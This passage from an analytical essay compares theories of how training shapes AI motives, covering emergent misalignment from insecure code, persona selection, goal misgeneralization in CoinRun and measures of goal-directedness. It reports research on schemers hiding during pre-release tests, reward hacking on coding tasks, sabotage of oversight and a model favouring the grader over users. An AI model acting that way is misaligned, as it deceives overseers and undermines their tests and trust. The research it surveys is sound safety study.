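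Companies also select models by testing them before release. Offering rewards for harmful behaviour may expose a model that wants reward, but a schemer has good reason to pass the test. Such testing should therefore favour models with the motives their developers intended or schemers that are good at hiding.

The theory also omits reflection. An AI that thinks about its own motives might change them even without a reward for doing so, much as someone brought up to please others might decide to stop. In a May 2026 follow-up, Mallen wished the original post had been clearer about this omission and said that reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. If so, a perfect record of what training rewarded could still lead to the wrong prediction.

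### Characters learned from text

A rival theory gives pretraining a much larger role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a language model to portray many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

One view is that a network needs to model characters to predict text. In one example, a woman called Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to track what each of them wants and knows. On this view, the assistant in a chat is another such character, so the goals and beliefs belong to that character, and the network is more like the author of its lines.

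To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give this response to this request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. In the terms of Bayes' rule,

P(character | request, response) ∝ P(response | request, character) × P(character)

The same response can therefore teach different things depending on the request. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

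A model can learn a behaviour from training text that doesn't demonstrate it. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it did so in German, though they had never trained it on an example of this. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states. The theory can explain this, because someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in the 19th century.

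This view is less helpful for predicting a model's limitations, such as GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes that no human would make to the limited abilities of the network portraying the assistant. This is reasonable, but we then need something else, such as McCoy and colleagues' word counts, to predict those mistakes.

### What a model learns from insecure code

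The best evidence that training examples can change a model's whole character comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and the response did not mention. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

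The effect also appeared in other models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialised in coding. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four models it tested less aligned, including the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Betley and colleagues used two controls. One had the same requests but secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The second is especially important because, if the code alone caused the misalignment, models should have become misaligned whether they learned to write it on request or unasked. The persona selection model explains the difference, since giving a teacher the examples they asked for is no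 sign of malice.

Dubiński and colleagues later tested this more thoroughly. They asked differently trained versions of GPT-4.1 eight questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. They also asked the questions in a form that resembled the training examples. They told the model that had learned from legitimate requests that the user was preparing materials for a class, and they asked models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat to give the answer as a Python string.

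| Further training of GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers, standard prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | near 0% | near 0% |
| Insecure code, requested for a legitimate reason | near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The control with legitimate requests is therefore less clean than it first seemed, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time after the same training, even with the class prompt. The results also count against a simple version of the persona theory, in which training turns the assistant into one malicious character that appears in every context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas" instead. In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were recipes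 for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

In these cases, we need both the character and the training data to predict the behaviour. Because the model has learned to portray someone malicious, we can expect harmful advice of many kinds, not just poisonous recipes. We know to look for it in contexts involving fish because the poisonous recipes in the training data all contained fish.

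A sceptic could say that the persona theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Much of the insecure code on the internet comes from careless programmers, so training on it might have produced a clumsy assistant rather than a malicious one. Some invented numbers show how much the theory's prediction depends on the details. Suppose that before training, the assistant has a 90% chance of being competent and helpful, a 9.9% chance of being careless and a 0.1% chance of being malicious. These characters would write flawed code 1%, 20% and 60% of the time. After one flawed example, Bayes' rule gives carelessness a probability of about 67% and malice about 2%. After five, the probability of malice is about 71%. But if careless programmers would write such code as often as malicious ones, no number of examples would make malice more likely than carelessness.

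The theory's prediction therefore depends on how malicious the examples look, so researchers should judge this before they see the result. They should also compare the model before and after training, since even a small rise in malice would support the theory. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to describe post-training as only this kind of updating, because it also creates some new internal features.

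An experiment at OpenAI makes carelessness a less likely explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A careless mechanic might give bad advice about brakes but would have no special reason to recommend robbery. Training on incorrect advice about health, law and several other subjects also made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not.

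### Where the two theories disagree

The behavioral selection model can partly explain the experiment with insecure code. In the control, where the requests for insecure code are legitimate, a motive to do what users ask would produce that code, so training should not weaken the motive. When nobody asks for flaws, that motive fits the examples badly. But this gives us no reason to expect praise for Nazis, which no training example contained, because a narrow motive to put flaws in code would have fitted the examples just as well. Mallen and Shlegeris could attribute the wider change to the prior, but the persona theory does better here because it predicts what sort of change will occur.

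Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating has produced a different result. In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that they had trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Both also cheated more than before on some unfamiliar tasks, including a game of chess against a computer. If the assistant becomes the sort of character who would cheat like this, we might expect it to become dishonest or malicious in other ways.

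Yudelson and Ivanov found that two models that had learned to cheat showed almost no misalignment on the questions from Betley and colleagues, and no increase on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. They then added instructions that called cheating evil or a sign of a misaligned model. The models cheated less for a while, then went back to it, still without becoming broadly misaligned. Both did become misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of bad text instead, so they were not immune.

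The behavioral selection model fits this result better, because the training had rewarded only cheating on coding tasks. Of the motives that Mallen and Shlegeris describe, a mixture of narrow ones seems the best match. Models with a general desire for reward should have looked for ways to cheat wherever they could raise a score. But in a maze task these models seldom looked for the file that determined their reward, though they exploited it successfully the few times they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a toolkit of tricks with a slight preference for using them. This is only modest support for the theory, which would also have allowed for a general desire for reward.

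Defenders of the persona theory reply that cheating on a coding test is not strong evidence of malice, since plenty of otherwise decent people look for shortcuts. That is plausible, but harder to maintain when the instructions have called cheating evil. Their second reply is that the models may have learned to ignore those instructions, since their reasoning never mentioned them.

The other reply is that text can teach a model to associate cheating with a particular kind of character. Yudelson and Ivanov discuss earlier work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who did find strong, broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Unlike Yudelson and Ivanov, MacDiarmid and colleagues had first trained their models on documents about ways to cheat. Those documents may have presented cheating as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. If so,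 someone could use the persona theory to predict when cheating will spread to other behaviour, but only if they knew what the model had read about cheating. Other differences between the experiments, including the models and the tasks, could also explain the results.

Whether training uses imitation or reward does not fully explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes referred to a character such as a "bad boy persona". In models that had cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. So far, the persona theory has fit the results better when training teaches a model to mislead the person asking, and the behavioral selection model has fit them better when training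 rewards a model for beating a test.

The theories also differ on what a model will do when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. A helpful character should usually do what the user wants, while a fitness-seeker should do what the grader rewards. Ordinary training tasks cannot show which kind of model it is. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

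*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants. The test trains two copies of the same model on sets of documents that match except that they imply opposite grader preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader, even if it never says so. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through reinforcement learning often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, as a fitness-seeker would.

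These versions of o3 had not been through safety training, so the result may not hold for the version OpenAI released. One could also describe them as playing an eager student who wants to please the examiner. But it would have been hard to think of that description by starting from the usual picture of a helpful assistant, whereas someone who knew that the grader alone determined o3's reward would have had a reason to run the test.

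## Whether training singles out one function or one goal

A complete record of an AI's training can fit more than one goal, such as wanting the grader's approval and wanting what the developers intended. Philosophers of biology have debated a similar problem for decades, usually with the example of a frog, whose evolutionary history also fits several accounts of what it is looking for.

### What a frog's detector is for

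A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. Where frogs evolved, many such things were flies, and flies are good food. Natural selection favoured the part of the visual system that detects them, but that part's function could be to detect flies, food, or small dark moving things. What counts as a mistake depends on which of these is its function. When a frog snaps at a thrown pellet, its visual system has made an error if its function is to detect food, but not if its function is to detect small dark moving things.

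The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished the things that a process selects from the properties it selects them for. If a sieve has round holes and all the round pebbles in a pile happen to be red, only red pebbles fall through. They fall through because they are round, so the sieve selects for shape and not for colour. Similarly, natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. This distinction does not settle the frog's case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The detector helped frogs because it responded to small dark moving things and those things were often food, so both properties contributed to its selection.

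Millikan's answer depends on the frog's prey-catching system, which uses the detector's signal. That system helped past frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means that food is there. Critics object that this makes the meaning too specific. A snap also didn't help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so by the same reasoning the signal might mean "uninfected food, and no crow".

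Neander's answer is that the detector is for responding to small, dark, moving things. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog has ever had. The detector can still make mistakes on this view, since a frog with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary species, the kimu, shows how much these two answers can differ. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation let some of them see red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. Selection favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that seeing red produces in a kimu means that there are fewer snorf this way, while on Neander's it means red.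 Pietroski pointed out that these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if it were planted among a crowd of snorf.

Neander's answer is better for predicting where the kimu will go, because it picks out what they respond to. Someone who thought the kimu were detecting the absence of snorf would expect them to stay away from the flag. Millikan's answer is more useful for predicting how selection will change the kimu. If red flags became common in the valley, selection would start to favour kimu that ignored them. Similarly, knowing what triggers an AI's behaviour may help more in predicting what it will do tomorrow, while knowing what earned the reward may help more in predicting how further training would change it.

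Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two sources of indeterminacy in what a signal means. The first is that a chain of causes leads to the signal, including both the prey and the light on the animal's retina. Artiga thinks Millikan has dealt with this one, because light on the retina does not feed the animal. The second is that the prey has many properties that helped the animal, such as being small, nutritious and not poisonous. Artiga proposes choosing the property that best explains why the others occur together. If a dragonfly ate only mosquitoes, its prey-detecting neurons would signal a mosquito, because being a mosquito explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, while being small does not explain why it is nutritious. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and other insects, so the signal means something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper",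 which is roughly "bug".

This gives sensible answers about meaning. For example, it implies that honeybees look for water, which is also how biologists describe them. But it is less helpful for prediction. Toads snap at small pieces of cardboard, and Artiga explains this by saying they misrepresent the cardboard as a fly. Someone who knew only that toads look for flies would not have expected them to snap at cardboard.

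Dennett saw nothing wrong with leaving such cases undecided. That seems right for predicting behaviour, since one can keep several candidates in mind and check where their predictions differ.

### Fodor's objection

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. The claim that it favoured frogs for catching flies, rather than for catching small dark things, is about what would have happened if the two had not occurred together, and Fodor asked what could make such a claim true. A gardener's intention can make a similar claim true. A grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market is selecting for price, even if the zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. But natural selection has no intentions. Laws about which traits win could also make the claim true,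 but Fodor doubted that there are any, because whether it helps an animal to be big or green depends on its other traits and its surroundings. Natural selection also cannot run a controlled experiment, in which one property changes and everything else stays the same.

Fodor's own treatment of the sieve suggests a reply. He accepted that the sieve sorts by shape, because how it works determines what would happen to a round green pebble. How a frog's eye works likewise determines what would happen if a pellet flew past. So there is a fact about which property the frog responds to, even if the properties have always occurred together. But we learn this fact by examining or testing the frog, and Fodor was right that the history of selection alone would not reveal it.

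Fodor compared selection to reinforcement, and the objection also applies to AI training. Developers have intentions, like the grandmother, but the training algorithm changes the weights in response to the reward and has no access to why the developers chose it. However, developers, unlike natural selection, can separate two properties on purpose, then test the system or train it again.

### Moving the coin

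Researchers did this with CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. Obstacles on the way to the coin kill the agent's character on contact, and a program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with a coin at the right-hand end and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

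Counting how often the agent got the coin would have been a poor way to discover this, because an agent can get the coin without seeking it. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent did not seek out the moved coin and kept moving right past it, yet it still got the coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5% of levels, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

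Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

A rough calculation shows why such a small share could matter. Suppose that an agent that wants the coin always gets it, while one that runs to the end gets a randomly placed coin 55% of the time by accident. If a share s of the training levels have randomly placed coins, then

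reward for running to the end / reward for seeking the coin = 1 − 0.45s

When s is zero, the ratio is exactly 1, so the reward never favours either goal, however long training lasts. When s is 0.02, the ratio is 0.991. If each round of training multiplied a motive's influence by the reward it earned, as in the example of the faulty tests, the influence of seeking the coin relative to running to the end would grow tenfold in about 255 rounds. Real training is messier, but it can still act on a small difference in reward.

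*Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. Agents in a maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained some to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and others with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. The second group kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

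"Run to the end of the level" could describe several goals, such as reaching the wall at the end or just moving right. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits moving right. But the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. Seeing a coin made no clear difference to these estimates. The researchers had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, yet the critic had learned to predict the most reward near the wall, and the part that chose actions had learned to move right. It may therefore be a mistake to look for one goal that training gave this system.

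Language models present the same problem with many more candidate functions and goals. The poisonous fish recipes, for example, fitted both a character who is malicious in every context and one who is malicious only when fish come up. Two of the experiments on language models separated such candidates, as moving the coin did. In one, users asked for insecure code, so that writing flawed programs no longer meant betraying the user. The other, the test on o3, separated pleasing the grader from doing what users or developers wanted.

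### By-products that training did not select

So far we have assumed that the detector or behaviour is for something. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) warned biologists against assuming this too readily. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Putting a dome on rounded arches creates these spaces whether or not an artist decorates them. At St Mark's, each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic that fits it so well that one might mistakenly think the space exists to hold it.

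Organisms may have spandrels too, and a feature's present use does not show why it arose. Gould and Lewontin accepted that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs for something, but they thought the legs had probably shrunk as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs.

Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists accepted stories about selection merely because they were plausible. In one study, a researcher placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males were less aggressive each time. The researcher concluded that selection had made males guard most fiercely before the eggs were laid, when a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognized the dummy from earlier showings. The researcher could have tested this by showing it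 to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team repeated the study with a related species, did not find the pattern, and suggested a new story about selection that fitted both results.

A spandrel in a neural network would be a feature that training reliably produces even though the feature's own effects never lowered the loss or raised the reward. One example is the CoinRun agents' habit of running through permeable walls. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so what it would have done next could not affect its reward. The habit came from a tendency to move right, which training did reward. GPT-4's decoding of "owl" as "own" may be another example. A preference for likely words helps with predicting text, but decoding ciphers incorrectly probably never helped.

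A feature is not a spandrel just because nobody can think of a use for it. Developers could get better evidence by training the network again without the situations in which the feature might have been useful. If the feature appears just as strongly, it probably did not arise because it was useful in those situations. If it is a by-product of another feature, it should disappear when developers prevent that feature from forming. Both tests would be expensive for a large language model, but developers could try them on smaller ones. Looking inside the network may sometimes be easier.

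The difference matters to developers who want to remove a behaviour. If training rewarded the behaviour directly, they can change the reward. If it is a spandrel, they have no reward to withdraw, so they have to penalize the behaviour or change whatever produces it. A spandrel can also acquire a function later, as the ones in Venice did when artists decorated them. If raters happen to like a pretrained model's accidental habit of phrasing, post-training will strengthen the habit for that reason.

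Spandrels are a problem for anyone who explains each behaviour by a reward for it, but less of a problem for McCoy and colleagues' approach, which allows errors to be side effects of learning to predict text. The warning about plausible stories still applies to all design-level explanations. If one supposed reward fails to explain a behaviour, it is easy to think of another, and the same is true of goals.

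### Dividing goals more finely

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, show that goals are at least as indeterminate as functions. Suppose a mouse in a maze always heads for the cheese. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece. It might want to eat it now, or claim it now and eat it later. It might only want to stop being hungry, or it might be after one of the proteins in the cheese. However detailed the description of a goal, one can add another condition and ask whether the agent was really pursuing that narrower goal. For example, a tennis player might want to win a match, or to win it in less than a certain number of minutes.

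Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model researchers chose to describe it. They accept that such measurements can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly. But they would prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents want.

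The argument is convincing against the idea that an agent has exactly one goal, which a good enough instrument would reveal. It is a weaker objection to using goals for prediction. "Wants cheese" and "wants cheese within five minutes" lead to different predictions only when the cheese is more than five minutes away. If that might happen, we can test the agent in a longer maze, and if it never does, either goal will do for prediction. Langosco and colleagues took this approach with the CoinRun agent. They acknowledged that other goals might also fit its behaviour, and tested the one that seemed most likely to be confused with moving right.

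A more serious difficulty is that nobody can test a distinction they have not thought of, and this applies to functions as well as goals. A developer who has never noticed that the coin is always at the end of the level will not think of moving it, whether they are asking what the agent wants or what training favoured.

### What narrows the choice

When two things always go together in training, the training record settles neither the agent's function nor its goal, so this indeterminacy is no reason to prefer one kind of explanation in general. The two kinds are useful at different times. Before anyone has tested the agent in a new situation, the training record is more useful, because it shows what always went together and so which tests are worth running. Someone who had only watched the agent play ordinary levels would have had less reason to suspect that it did not care about the coin.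 After the test, we can predict the agent's route through thousands of new levels from its goal of moving right, which we could not do from the training record alone.

Goal-based explanation has an extra source of doubt, because a wrong belief can look like a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that had learned to pursue the coin might not recognize it in an unfamiliar place. The agent would then run past the coin because of a wrong belief rather than a wrong goal, and would need different training.

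We can rule out some candidates by looking at what the system can detect. Neander's point about frogs also applies to training, which cannot favour a response to something that makes no difference to the network's input. If a game-playing agent has no memory and the screen shows no clock, the agent cannot be trying to finish within a minute. This test rules out many of the more specific goals that Rajcic and Søgaard have in mind, but far fewer for a language model, which can respond to almost anything people can put into words.

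A network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some things more readily than others, can also help predict its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The reward in training was consistent with a preference for either colour or shape. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Someone could have predicted this from the networks' bias towards colour, but not from the reward alone.

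Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to pick up substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or come up more often. In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many they had. Someone who knew that keys were scarce in training, and that agents find keys more often than they open chests, could have guessed that this might happen.

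Developers can also reduce the indeterminacy by varying the training data, but only if the variation separates the goals the agent might be learning. The game's levels already had very different layouts and obstacles, but this didn't help the agents learn to go for the coin, because the coin was always in the same place. Moving it in a few levels did help. But even an agent that has learned to find the coin anywhere might be looking for its colour or its shape, and developers won't know which until they give it a choice between the two.

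## How to measure whether a goal predicts behaviour

The CoinRun agents moved right so consistently that a goal could describe their behaviour. Many AI systems are less consistent. For example, a language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If this happens often enough, knowing the model's goal will not help much in predicting what it does. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour.

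### Comparing goals by likelihood

The simplest method is to work out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate goal. Imagine ten levels of a game like CoinRun with the coin moved, where the agent can go either to the coin or to the end of the level. Assume that, whatever its goal, it makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. It goes to the end in eight levels and to the coin in two. An agent that wants to reach the end has then made eight right choices and two mistakes, and an agent that wants the coin has made two right choices and eight mistakes:

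P(choices | reach the end) = 0.9⁸ × 0.1²

P(choices | get the coin) = 0.1⁸ × 0.9²

Dividing one by the other gives 9⁶, so the choices favour "reach the end" over "get the coin" by about 531,000 to 1.

But the agent might just have a habit of pressing right, and no goal of reaching the end of the level. To check, we could build ten more levels in which the only way to the end is a detour to the left. If the agent takes the detour only once, we would have to count one of its choices as a mistake under "press right" and nine under "reach the end". The odds in favour of "press right" would be 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1.

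Such odds are easy to overinterpret. They assume independent trials, so they would mean much less if the agent had got stuck on the same ledge every time. They also compare only two candidates. A prediction that the agent chooses at random would give its first ten choices a probability of 0.5¹⁰, and "reach the end" is favoured over that prediction by only 4.4 to 1. Finally, the odds depend on the error rate. If the agent makes mistakes 20% of the time, they fall to 4⁶ (about 4,100 to 1) and 4⁸ (about 66,000 to 1).

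### Agents and devices

"Press right" is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and hardly a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) uses "device" for a system described by such a rule and "agent" for a system described by what it is trying to achieve. The paper's test gives the probability that a system is an agent, based only on its behaviour.

The system receives an input at each step and returns an output. A device rule, d, gives a probability to each possible output, based on everything that has happened so far. An agent has a utility function, u, which says how good each situation is. It takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, its error rate. The test adds up how well all the rules, and all the utility functions, fit what the system did:

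device score = sum over all d of w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d)

agent score = sum over all u of w(u) × P(outputs | inputs, u)

P(agent | behaviour) = agent score / (agent score + device score)

The weights w(d) and w(u) express how plausible each rule or utility function was beforehand, and each set adds to 1. The last formula assumes the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device before anyone watched it.

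In one version of the test, a rule that takes L bits to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so long rules start at a disadvantage. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it doesn't look ahead. One of the networks in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plays well just by reacting to the board. Its rule is an enormous list of parameters, which takes far longer to write down than the goal of winning at Go. For a thermostat, the rule and the goal are about equally short, which fits Dennett's view that it is a borderline case.

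Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ rules.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
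| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route still counted as agent-like because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A device rule fitted this run better if the test allowed only one goal per run. If the test allowed an occasional change of goal, the agent description fitted much better.

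The test only compares explanations with each other, so the one it favours can still predict badly. In the random run, the test gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, even though the device rules predicted its moves slightly worse than assigning a 25% chance to each of the four directions.

The result also depends on the error rate we assume. Orseau and colleagues usually averaged over every error rate from 0 to 100%. If we did that in the coin example, "reach the end" and "get the coin" would tie, because an agent that wants the coin and is wrong 80% of the time behaves like one that wants the end and is wrong 20% of the time. To separate them, we have to assume that an agent usually does what serves its goal.

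A device rule such as "press right" is not a design-level explanation, because it only describes what the agent does. The design-level explanation is that the coin was always on the right in training, so pressing right earned rewards. Orseau and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the design stance, but this training history could help to set the weights. Someone who had seen the training levels would have given "press right" a high weight before watching the agent play. Orseau and colleagues mention that the weights could depend on an observer's background knowledge, but they did not try this with a training record.

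### How far a goal improves on guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a device rule.

Suppose a system chooses among n options. Call the option it chooses d, what it knows at the time s, and the utility function we want to test U. We need to say how a system with this utility function would behave if it were imperfect. MacDermott and colleagues assume that, for any given level of success, it behaves as randomly as that level allows, since anything more specific would be an extra assumption. For a single choice, this leads to the formula

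P(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / sum over all options d′ of exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

E[U | d, s] is the utility the system can expect from option d. The number β measures how reliably it picks better options. When β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best option. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system's real choices best:

MEG = highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

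The average is over the choices the system actually makes, and ln(1/n) is the score for guessing at random among n options. For a series of choices, one adds up the terms.

In the paper's example, some cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best β makes the formula predict this 80% rate, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

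The agent that went to the end of the level in eight out of ten trials also has a MEG of 0.19 for reaching the end. In the levels with a detour, it reached the end only once, but its MEG is higher, at 0.37. Because β can be negative, MEG is as high for reliably missing a goal as for reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign. Across all 20 levels, the agent reached the end nine times, and using a single β gives a MEG of about 0.005. "Reach the end" is therefore fairly useful for predicting the agent's behaviour in the original levels, but almost useless when half of the levels have a detour.

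A MEG score therefore measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in a particular set of situations, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation. We cannot infer from a high score in familiar situations whether the goal will predict behaviour in new ones, which is what we wanted to know. They suggest that deliberately changing a system's situation might separate its true goals from those that have only fit its behaviour so far, but they leave this to future work.

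The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its moves were made more random. The score for the true reward also fell when the target was enlarged from one square to four, which made the task easier, even though the agent still played perfectly. If many ways of behaving would succeed, success is weak evidence that an agent was trying to succeed, as when the CoinRun agents got the coin by accident.

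Applying MEG to a language model is much harder. The evaluator has to choose which outcomes the goal might be about. The model's text is a poor choice, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for having the goal of producing that output. An outcome in the world, such as whether a program works, would be more informative. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, and it may be intractable for complex ones. Rajcic and Søgaard add that MEG assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

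Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, sought a measure that is easier to compute: how much more likely a policy is to come from solving a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a policy at random. To adapt this to language models, they trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether its training had scored every token or only a few, which they treated as analogous to frequent and rare rewards. The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that it can recognise a kind of training, which is far from showing that a model has a goal.

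A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. An agent that wants the coin but cannot jump will look as if it does not want it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by measuring how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal.

Even perfect measurements of past behaviour leave some predictions open. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an observer can rule out a decision in a new environment only if some alternative would be better under every internal model of the world that fits what the AI has done. This may leave one possible decision or many. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that this result assumes the AI's utility function is known. If the goal is uncertain too, as it was for the CoinRun agent, the observer can rule out even fewer decisions.

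### Whether language models fail consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose a model's code passes a test in 1 attempt out of 10. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.9. The bias is also 0.9, so bias² is 0.81. The remaining 0.09 is variance, the incoherent part, which makes up only 10% of the error.

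The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would resist being shut down. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

The clearest result was that the more a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were more incoherent than those with less, but about equally accurate.

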